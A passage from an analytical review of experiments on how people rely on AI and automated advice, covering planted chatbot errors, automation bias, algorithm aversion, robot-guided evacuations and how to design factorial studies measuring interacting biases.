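People who consulted the chatbot that gave wrong answers followed it four times out of five. That figure overstates how often it misled them, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong.

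Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate of the harm. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points. People opened the chatbot in 52.8 percent of cases, so if it affected only those cases, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, per consultation. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points overall and, under the same assumption, by about 46 points per consultation.

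Since 92.7 percent of consultations ended in the right answer when the chatbot was right, people would have solved about 46 percent of those puzzles without it. So out of 100 consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, people followed its advice in about 80. Without the advice, they would have been right in roughly 27 of these and wrong in the other 53.

The harm was still considerable. A loss of 27 out of 46 means that when the chatbot was wrong, people gave almost 60 percent fewer right answers on those puzzles than they otherwise would have. Incorrect prescribing alerts did similar harm in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

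### Accepting advice and judging it

The two rates of following advice also determine the signal detection scores for discrimination (d′) and acceptance (c, which is negative when people accept advice readily). The table shows both scores for all three experiments, counting only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
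| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

People readily accepted advice in every condition. Without pay and feedback, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. As in the study of bleeding, the acceptance scores include cases where people would have reached the same answer alone, so the scores overstate how readily people gave up their own views.

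The participants' readiness to accept the advice may have been reasonable. With a d′ of 0.62, a c of −1.14 is ideal if the chatbot is right about two-thirds of the time. It was right about half of the time in the experiment, but nobody had told the participants that. Anyone who expected a well-known chatbot to solve at least two-thirds of such puzzles had reason to accept its answers this often.

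The low d′ is better evidence of effort-saving, because people could have raised it by checking. Checking these puzzles takes little effort and usually works. For example, adding up the prices of the bat and the ball takes a few seconds and almost certainly exposes a wrong answer. But in the first two experiments participants apparently lost nothing by being wrong, so even a quick check would not have been worth the effort. People also have little reason to suspect an error when a quick answer matches their own first thought.

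### Thirty seconds, twenty cents

If people turn to a chatbot to save effort, they should use it more when thinking becomes harder. In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.9) and did not clearly follow it more once they had opened it, although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to increase reliance. This counts against the idea that people use the chatbot simply to save effort, though typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

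Without a chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. In the analysis that pools all the experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, so a correct chatbot gave no protection on average. Shaw and Nave nevertheless argue that the chatbot protected people from this loss when it was right. Frequent users did lose less accuracy than people who rarely used the chatbot, but participants chose how often to use it.

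Some of the 450 participants in the third experiment received 20 cents for each right answer and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for people who received neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

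| | No chatbot | Chatbot wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

As the table shows, pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles with or without a chatbot, but wrong advice still made them miss the same proportion of the puzzles they could have solved. People may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they solved more puzzles themselves. Shaw and Nave instead take the increase in rejections as evidence that pay and feedback reduce uncritical reliance. The proportions are imprecise because each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot, and they would be harder to compare if pay and feedback also changed how often people opened the chatbot.

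The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Twenty cents gives people a reason to check, which should help if they had been saving effort. When people are told that their answer was wrong after they followed the chatbot, they learn that it makes mistakes, which should help if they had trusted it too much. Payment without feedback helped only a little in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, but people could not have worked out the answers to those film questions by thinking harder.

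### Is "cognitive surrender" more than saving effort?

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one part of a problem, such as the arithmetic, but keeps control of the reasoning. In their theory, AI acts as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. They describe surrender as "a reallocation of cognitive control rather than mere effort saving". They attribute it to fluent, confident answers that people treat as authoritative.

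Some of their results suggest that saving effort is not the only reason people follow advice. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for people working alone. We might expect people who know they have skipped the work to save effort to feel less sure. But part of the increase was justified, because the chatbot raised average accuracy from 45.8 to about 51 percent, and people who did not know about the planted errors had reason to expect a larger benefit.

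Trust in AI was also a stronger predictor than need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. Across all three experiments, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the gap between performance with right and wrong advice by 2.8, measured in odds. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition reduced the gap by 17 percent. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, but were not reliably less likely to follow it once they had. People with higher trust opened it and followed its wrong answers more often.

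That pattern is consistent with both explanations. Opening the chatbot saves participants the work of solving the puzzle, and in the first experiment need for cognition predicted whether they opened it. Trust may then determine whether they think its answer is worth checking. Participants filled in both questionnaires after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much they said they trusted it.

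Shaw and Nave's method of counting surrender is a bigger weakness. When the chatbot was wrong, they classed a consultation as surrender if the person followed the advice (73.2 percent) and as offloading if the person rejected it and got the puzzle right (19.7 percent). In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected the advice and were still wrong. A person who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for a minute, arrived at ten cents and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered. And someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle unaided has not obviously offloaded anything.

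The results cover accuracy and whether people followed the chatbot's answers, but not what people did between reading an answer and adopting it, so they cannot show that people gave up control of their reasoning. People also did not always take the easy route. They left the chatbot closed on almost half of the puzzles, and in the second experiment 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never.

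Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender may be the best choice when a system is more accurate than the person. If so, surrender is a way of reaching an answer rather than an error, and evidence for it has to come from how people reach their answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets a fall in study time and retained knowledge among mathematics students as a sign of surrender on a large scale. But students who used AI only to avoid work would also study less and remember less, so this finding does not distinguish surrender from effort-saving.

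### People who checked and still followed

The most direct evidence against a simple effort account comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named its cause, and the student could check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs. Each reading appeared only after a click and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer logged exactly what each student opened. The students had spent a day learning to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses.

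In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault.

If the 18 followed the aid to avoid checking, the log should show missing checks. It does for seven of them. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

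Manzey and colleagues then compared how long people spent on each reading. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right, as if they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it fits the attention model that Manzey proposed with Parasuraman.

The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this idea by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, six of them without opening everything they needed. Of the five who had opened everything, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Of the 77 students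 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened all the necessary readings | Had opened all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Second experiment | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the aid had looked at all the evidence they needed. The numbers are small, and in earlier experiments with the same task, most people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully. But the result shows why a log of clicks or eye movements is not enough to prove that someone checked.

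People who look at a gauge without taking in its reading might still be saving effort. Clicking on the gauge takes a second, but comparing its reading with what the diagnosis implies takes thought, so a student could follow the instruction to check while doing only the easy part. Under the checking rule, this is a poor choice, because the click takes some effort and gives almost no chance of finding an error. A person weighing effort against benefit would either think about the reading or not click at all.

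Other results from the same study support the effort account. Students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when a check needed only two and 93.1 percent when it needed three or four, and they completed 91.1 percent of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system. As the session went on, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential and kept opening nearly all of the essential ones. They mostly cut the checks that gained them least, as the checking rule recommends, whereas people who only wanted to avoid work would have cut both kinds.

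### After the aid has failed

In the second experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake on the first fault of the session. Two of these 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the early mistake. In the groups with the longest sessions, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings on later faults, and the others opened 92.0 percent.

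A long run of correct diagnoses, by contrast, did not make people careless. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people get into the habit of skipping checks when a machine keeps being right. A session of a few hours may be too short for such a habit to form.

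The effect of the early failure could be a sensible response to evidence. Someone who starts with no idea of the aid's accuracy and sees 20 correct diagnoses would reasonably put the chance of an error next time at 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent. Someone who also saw one failure would put it at 2 in 23, or 8.7 percent. Under the assumptions of the first example, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 6.7 percent, so the first person should skip the check and the second should make it.

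The same reasoning could explain why trust and checking changed differently over time. Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid continued to give correct diagnoses, but they went on checking almost everything. One failure followed by five correct diagnoses implies an error rate of about 25 percent, and 15 more correct diagnoses bring it down to 8.7 percent. Trust can rise substantially as the estimated error rate falls from 25 to 8.7 percent, even though checking is still worth the effort.

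## Memorable errors, first impressions and prior beliefs

In Manzey and colleagues' study, the students who checked more carefully after the aid failed early may have learned sensibly from the failure. Availability may also have influenced them, because the failure was easy to recall. People who vividly remember a machine's mistake may think it fails more often than it does, while a long run of uneventful successes may make a failure hard to imagine.

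### How memory can distort an error rate

Suppose a machine is right in 94 of 100 cases, and a person remembers all 6 errors but only half of the successes. That person recalls 6 errors in 53 cases, an error rate of 11 percent. Students in Skitka's flight simulator estimated the aid's error rate at about 18 percent when it was actually 6 percent. They would have reached that figure if they remembered every error and 29 percent of the successes, but the experimenters' warning about the aid could also explain their estimate.

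Memory can also make a machine seem more reliable than it is. If the same machine is right 94 percent of the time and its errors occur at random, its last ten answers will all be right about 54 percent of the time (0.94¹⁰). A person who judges it by those ten answers would remember no failures. Availability can therefore explain either too little reliance or too much, so researchers testing for it have to specify in advance which cases should be easiest to recall.

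For a sensible learner who starts with no idea of the machine's accuracy, only the number of errors matters:

estimated error rate = (errors + 1) / (cases + 2)

After 40 cases with four errors, the estimated error rate is 5 / 42, or 12 percent, whatever the order of the cases. To test for availability, researchers can show everyone the same 40 cases and four errors but vary how memorable the errors are. Half the participants would see the errors among the first ten cases and half among the last ten. Within each half, some would see only a notice that the machine was wrong, and others the same notice beside a photograph of the patient. All four groups should estimate 12 percent. If people rely on what comes to mind, estimates should be highest when the errors are recent and shown with a photograph.

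Recent errors deserve extra weight if the machine may have changed, so researchers should tell participants that a computer shuffled the cases. A bizarre mistake, such as labelling a chest X-ray as a foot, may also reveal more about a system than a near miss does, so researchers should vary only the photograph and keep the mistake the same. They should also ask participants how often they think the machine errs. If the photographs reduce reliance without raising that estimate, something other than availability is responsible, such as fear of blame.

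### Abandoning a forecaster after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that errors drive people away from algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted business students' percentile ranks among their classmates. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count in ten paid rounds. Before choosing, some received feedback on 15 practice forecasts made by the model, by themselves or by both, while others saw no results.

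People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and this happened in all four studies that varied what people saw. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. (In one study this last difference could be due to chance, but it was clear in a larger repetition.)

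The table gives average confidence in the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Results seen before choosing | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own forecasts only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's forecasts only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People's confidence in the model clearly fell after they saw its forecasts, but seeing their own forecasts did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

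Participants were probably right to lose some confidence in the model. They had been told it was sophisticated, but it missed by 23 percentiles on average. If the students' ranks were evenly spread, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by 25. However, the participants' own practice forecasts missed by about 27, so they had even more reason to doubt themselves. The effect also appeared when the model was much better than people, in a task about ranking US states by airline passengers. There, the model was off by about four places and people by about eight.

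Reasonable learning therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but this doesn't show that availability is the cause. Participants saw either a full set of results or none, and no two groups saw the same errors in more and less memorable forms. Loss of confidence doesn't fully explain their choices either, because most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice.

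Another explanation does not involve memory. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), a review of breast imaging, cites later work by Dietvorst and Bharti on "diminishing sensitivity" to forecasting error. People with this trait feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a small miss more strongly than the difference between a big miss and a slightly bigger one. They may therefore prefer an erratic forecaster who is occasionally exactly right to a steadier one with a lower average error.

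### When the errors come first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues varied whether people saw an AI system's strengths or weaknesses first. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of research on AI explanations, people who saw the strengths first made more errors and were more prone to automation bias. Those who saw the weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the system.

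This comes closer to testing availability because it varies the order of people's experiences. But the result fits poorly with the simplest version of the idea. People who met the weaknesses last were the least wary, when they should have been the most wary if recent errors are the easiest to recall.

Availability could still play a part, because people also tend to remember the first items in a series. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) lists this tendency among 20 biases that matter for the design of AI, along with the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. For both, the paper offers only questions about how AI systems might use the bias.

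Nourani and colleagues call their effect anchoring, but the supposed anchor is an impression of the whole system. Experiments in which a random number shifts an estimate do not show that impressions work the same way.

Order can also affect sensible people while they are still learning. By the formula above, someone who has seen five successes should estimate an error rate of 14 percent, and someone who has seen five failures should estimate 86 percent. Once each has seen five successes and five failures, both should estimate 50 percent. In the meantime, the first person will rely on the system more and make different mistakes. To show that order has too much influence, researchers need to compare people's decisions after they have seen the same record in different orders.

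Even then, the groups may not have noticed the same things. A person who trusts the system after a good start checks it less and so notices fewer of its later mistakes. Early success could keep reliance high through effort-saving, without distorting memory. Researchers could prevent this by telling everyone after each case whether the system was right.

People's knowledge of the subject also matters, because a novice may not notice an error that would put off an expert. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) studied first impressions in relation to expertise, and noted that little research had examined the order in which people see a system's outputs. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues can't show whether that order matters, because every reader began with ten correct suggestions.

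### Following a robot that got lost

Nearly three in five participants in a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). This seems to contradict the idea that errors discourage people from relying on automation. *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, describes the procedure.

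About 300 students followed a guide robot through a virtual copy of a real laboratory. The robot went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. Then the students faced either a simulated fire, with the smell of smoke and warm air, or a simulated shooting, with screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it. Fifty-nine percent did, passing a safe exit or hiding place on the way towards the flames or gunfire.

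The students evidently knew how to reach safety, since all of them fled or hid when the robot shut down. Effort-saving is also an unlikely explanation, because leaving by a nearby exit takes little effort and, in a real fire, would prevent enormous harm.

But the 59 percent does not show that the robot's earlier errors had no effect, because 홍 mentions no group that followed a robot with a perfect record. The errors may have made no difference, but if 90 percent would have followed a robot with a perfect record, the errors put off about a third of those people. Dietvorst and colleagues measured a difference between groups, whereas the Merced figure is the share who followed the robot in one condition, so the two results may not conflict.

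An older experiment compared people who had seen a robot fail with people who had not. In 2016, researchers at Georgia Tech had 26 people follow a robot to a room and then set off a fire alarm with artificial smoke. The robot had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier, but all 26 followed it in the emergency, which surprised the researchers (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016). However, only 13 people had seen the robot fail. Even if a quarter of people would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, a group that small could by chance include none of them.

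Follow-up tests suggest that the timing of an error matters. The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot in the emergency was to have it make errors during the emergency itself, according to a passage of their paper quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Even then, some people followed it. CBS News reports that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency.

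Availability could explain the difference, because an error during the emergency is the most recent one and probably the easiest to recall. But it is also the most relevant evidence. A person might reasonably think that a robot that gets lost on an ordinary errand could still have a reliable evacuation route programmed into it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had less reason to excuse the model's errors in this way, because they saw it err on the task for which they then had to choose a forecaster. To separate relevance from recency, researchers could have the robot fail at an evacuation drill a week before the emergency or at an ordinary errand a minute before it.

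The two situations also differ in other ways. The forecasting participants made an explicit choice without time pressure, while the students were already walking behind the robot when the danger began. The robot had also admitted its mistakes, which may have restored some trust. The Merced researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them look to others for support, so they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

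This last idea has some support, since 69 percent of students followed a humanoid robot and 49 percent followed one that did not look human. If half of the students met each type, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 31 percentage points. Both robots had made the same kind of error, so learning from errors can't explain the gap. Students may instead have assumed that a humanoid robot was more capable.

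Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot when it made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. Looking human therefore does not always protect a robot from the effects of its errors, and whether an error deters people may depend on what they are doing with the robot.

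Virtual reality is probably not the main weakness of the Merced study, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in virtual reality and found closely matching exit choices, evacuation times and trust. But people in a physical mock fire may also suspect that they are safe. The Georgia Tech researchers considered this possibility. They also considered that participants may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. Someone who follows a robot for these reasons has not misjudged its accuracy.

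### Advice that fits what people already believe

People have prior beliefs about the case as well as about the machine. Confirmation bias could make them accept wrong advice that fits those beliefs and reject advice of the same quality that doesn't. But a higher acceptance rate for advice that fits their beliefs is not enough to show this bias.

Suppose a doctor is 80 percent sure that a patient has pneumonia and then consults an AI system that is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has it.

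| AI's answer | Doctor's new probability of pneumonia | Doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 92% | Pneumonia |
| No pneumonia | 57% | Pneumonia |

This doctor follows Bayes' rule exactly, but accepts all the advice that fits the first diagnosis and rejects all the advice that contradicts it. Both kinds of advice are equally strong, multiplying or dividing the odds of pneumonia by three. A doctor with confirmation bias would change the odds by a larger factor when the advice agreed. Researchers therefore need to ask for probabilities and compare the factors by which the odds change. Changes in percentage points would mislead them, because this doctor's probability rises by 12 points when the advice agrees and falls by 23 when it disagrees.

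If the doctor doesn't know how accurate the system is, agreement also affects how good it seems. If the system is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half of the time), advice that matches the doctor's view raises the chance that it is good from 50 to 60 percent, while contrary advice lowers it to 34 percent. A user's first impression of a machine can therefore depend on what the user already believed, even without faulty reasoning. If that belief is wrong, a machine that shares the error will look better than one that corrects it.

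Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice when it matches a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they compared a prediction from an algorithm with an equivalent prediction from a human expert. They did not find in any of the experiments that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

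In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the earlier result may not hold for officials in general.

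People in the second experiment treated advice differently depending on whom it concerned, which could lead to unfair decisions. They treated the human expert's advice the same way, so the effect was not a special deference to machines. A simple count of accepted advice would not distinguish this selective treatment from deference to machines.

Prior beliefs may also affect what people learn from a machine. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) showed people how an AI system weighted each piece of information in its predictions. People changed their own weighting to match, but they unevenly adjusted their beliefs about which information mattered, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. If so, an explanation could strengthen a mistaken belief that the user and the system share.

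Shared beliefs can also look like automation bias. Suppose a machine is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, and a person working without help makes 100 of the same errors. On a task with two answers, that person agrees with 67 percent of the wrong advice without seeing it. Even if their errors were independent, a person who is right 70 percent of the time would agree with 30 percent of the wrong advice. A study that records only final answers would count all of this agreement as following wrong advice.

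The same difficulty affects the evidence for confirmation bias in Rosbach and colleagues' earlier paper on tumour cells. That evidence came from cases where the AI's figure was close to a pathologist's own mistaken estimate. Suppose the true value is 60 percent, a pathologist first estimates 40, the AI's figure is 42 and the final estimate is 41. The final estimate is 19 points off and close to the AI's wrong figure, but the pathologist would have been about as wrong alone. The one-point change closes half the gap to the AI's figure, but it may only be rounding.

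### How much of the breast-imaging account is extrapolation?

Reviews often list availability, anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias together and describe how AI affects each. Conti and colleagues do this for 14 biases in breast imaging, and label AI's effect on seven as evidence-based and on the other seven as theoretical. They state that the evidence for the theoretical seven comes from broader research on bias and AI, and that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited.

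| Basis given for AI's effect | Biases |
|---|---|
| Evidence-based | Availability, nonavailability (overlooking diagnoses one has never met), confirmation, anchoring, automation, framing, premature closure |
| Theoretical | Satisfaction of report, attribution, satisfaction of search, inattentional blindness, hindsight, regret, commission |

The evidence-based half is less well supported than its label implies. Four references support all seven entries, and the one for automation bias is a narrative review. Several entries state only that AI "may" or "could" have an effect. Conti and colleagues suggest that AI could worsen confirmation bias by encouraging radiologists to confirm its suggestions, or reduce it by providing an independent view.

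Each of the 14 entries concerns AI's effect on a single bias, and none gives evidence that one bias strengthens another. Some of the clinical examples fit more than one label. To illustrate anchoring, Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist who notices worrying features but dismisses them after trusting an AI's low cancer score. This could equally be called automation bias, or simply too much trust in the machine.

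In their entry on availability, Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who has recently seen several aggressive cancers and so overestimates the risk in a young patient. They propose that AI can help by drawing attention back to statistics. They discuss reactions to machine errors separately, under algorithm aversion, where they write that early mistakes by an AI can reduce reliance disproportionately, especially among clinicians who are confident in their own diagnoses. To show that the reduction is disproportionate, a study would have to compare it with what a sensible clinician should infer about the system's accuracy from the same mistakes.

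## Designing a study that shows how the shortcuts combine

To find out whether one bias strengthens another, researchers have to vary at least two suspected causes in the same study, so that people face neither cause, one of them, or both. Psychologists call this a factorial design.

### Forty files and six groups

Suppose researchers use the clerk's task. Each person looks through 40 files of 60 claims each, estimates what percentage of the claims in each file lack a signature, and earns money for accurate estimates. An adviser's figure is correct for 32 of the files and about 25 percentage points off for the other eight. A person counts as following wrong advice if their final estimate is closer to the adviser's figure than to the true one. This rule works whether or not the person gave an earlier answer.

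The researchers vary three things. Half the people see the advice before they answer, and half answer first and revise after seeing it. Half believe an AI system produced the figures, and half believe a person did. The effort of checking varies from file to file. For 20 of the files, all 60 signature boxes appear on one screen beside the advice. For the other 20, each box appears only after a click and a one-second wait. Nobody has a time limit, so the wait makes a full check more tedious but no less likely to succeed. Each set of 20 files contains four of the eight wrong figures, and the researchers swap the two sets for half the people.

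| Group | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Figure labelled as the AI's | – |
| 2 | Figure labelled as a person's | – |
| 3 | – | Figure labelled as the AI's, then a second answer |
| 4 | – | Figure labelled as a person's, then a second answer |
| 5 | – | A second answer without advice |
| 6 | A number that a computer draws at random | – |

Group 5 shows how often people answer close to the wrong figure without having seen it. Its first answers are the right comparison for groups 1 and 2, who answer once, and its second answers for groups 3 and 4. Without this group, researchers would mistake ordinary inconsistency for the AI's influence, as in the pathology study.

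The researchers should tell every participant the true accuracy of the advice, 80 percent. Rastogi and colleagues overstated the AI's accuracy to induce anchoring, and they defend the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic because a system may face data that differ from the data it learned from. But if researchers overstate the accuracy, they can't distinguish a biased participant from one who sensibly believed the false figure.

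The advice also has to be equally accurate under both labels and at both costs. Otherwise people might follow one kind more often because it is more accurate. The researchers can also keep the labels truthful by collecting estimates from people and AI systems beforehand and using only figures that both a person and a system gave. The advice should be just a number, because showing a fluent paragraph from the AI and a terse note from a person would mix the effect of wording with the effect of the label. Sánchez considers it plausible that the fluent, confident language of generative models increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

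### What each comparison isolates

Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 gives the effect of seeing advice first. That effect includes more than anchoring, because people who answer first have already done some of the work, and their own answer may anchor them as well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies. Participants answered before seeing advice in 20 of them and saw the advice at once in only four, so few of the studies could compare the two orders.

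Comparing the two kinds of file measures the effect of making checks tedious. Each person sees both kinds, so differences between people in trust or ability largely cancel out.

The study needs the labels because earlier results conflict. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of advice to people preparing and analysing data, cites six studies in which people trusted or relied on humans more than AI and three that found the opposite. In the clerk's task, both labels come with the same stated accuracy, so a sensible person should treat them alike.

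The main question is whether effort-saving produces anchoring or the two act separately. If they act separately, making checking tedious should lead people to follow wrong advice more often, by about the same amount whether they see the advice before or after giving their own answer. If effort-saving produces anchoring, the increase should be larger when they see the advice first, because they then start from the adviser's number and stop adjusting sooner.

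However, a larger increase would not be enough to show that people anchored on the advice. People who see the advice first can also copy it without opening a single claim, which need not involve adjusting from an anchor. Exact copies are easy to count, but the count can't distinguish the two explanations, because in Lieder's model copying is adjustment with zero steps.

Group 6 provides a better test because nobody has a reason to copy a random number. Suppose 40 percent of the claims in a file lack a signature. Some people draw 65 for that file and others draw 15. The pull of the number is

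(average estimate after 65 − average estimate after 15) / (65 − 15)

If the averages are 42 and 38 when all the boxes are on one screen, the pull is 4 / 50, or 0.08. If they are 47 and 35 when each box takes a click and a wait, the pull is 12 / 50, or 0.24. An increase like this would be good evidence that saving effort strengthens anchoring. If the pull stayed at 0.08, something other than saving effort, such as one-sided recall, would have to explain the anchoring.

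Even then, an increase could have two causes. People who open fewer claims may stop thinking sooner, or they may think just as hard but have less evidence to set against the number. To tell these apart, the researchers could show each person in another group the boxes that one person in group 6 chose to open, with no effort needed to open them. If the number shifts this new group's judgments just as much, the lack of evidence is enough to explain the result.

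| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Tedious checking adds the same amount of following in both orders | Effort-saving and the order of advice act separately |
| Tedious checking adds more when advice comes first | Effort-saving strengthens anchoring, or people copy without looking |
| A random number pulls harder when checking is tedious | Effort-saving strengthens anchoring |
| The AI label adds following only when checking is tedious | Trust affects whether people check |
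| The AI label adds as much when all the evidence is on screen | People defer to the AI even when they can see the evidence |

### When 57 percent is both more and less than expected

Suppose people follow 20 percent of wrong advice when they answer before seeing it and checking is easy. The figure rises to 35 percent if they see the advice first, 40 percent if checking is tedious, and 57 percent if both are true.

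Whether 57 percent is more than the two causes would produce separately depends on how we combine their effects. Adding the two increases to the baseline gives 20 + 15 + 20 = 55 percent, which is less than 57. But many statistical programs work with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Seeing advice first multiplies them by 2.15, and tedious checking multiplies them by 2.67. Together they give odds of 1.44, or 59 percent, which is more than 57.

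The causes might also work independently. Of the 80 people in 100 who resist wrong advice at baseline, 15 would follow it if they saw it first, and 20 would follow it if checking were tedious. If each cause sways the same share of people whether or not the other is present, then with both present 80 × (65 / 80) × (60 / 80) ≈ 49 people still resist, and 51 percent follow.

| Rule for combining the causes | Predicted | Observed result of 57% is |
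|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | 51% | Higher |
| Add percentage points | 55% | Higher |
| Multiply odds | 59% | Lower |
| Multiply percentages | 70% | Lower |

Two causes interact, in the statistical sense, when their joint effect differs from what a chosen rule predicts, such as adding or multiplying their separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) that two causes that both affect an outcome must interact on some scale, so reporting an interaction without naming the scale is not very informative. In one of their examples, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95 percent with smoking only, 0.67 percent with asbestos only and 4.5 percent with both. The joint risk is about three percentage points more than adding predicts, but only 78 percent of what multiplying predicts. If a study of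 the shortcuts produced a similar pattern, a researcher who picked the rule after seeing the data could report either that the shortcuts reinforce each other or that they weaken each other.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, advise choosing the scale to suit the question. They simulate a mentoring scheme that lowers the chance of quitting from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among staff on site. Mentoring reduces the odds of quitting by a larger factor among remote staff, but it reduces the probability by more percentage points among staff on site. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should therefore mentor the staff on site.

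Percentage points suit the question of whether shortcuts combine, because they allow a simple count of people. Suppose that neither cause ever makes anyone less likely to follow wrong advice. Some people follow only when both causes are present. For others, either cause is enough. Adding the two separate effects leaves out the people who need both and counts the people who need only one of the two twice. So

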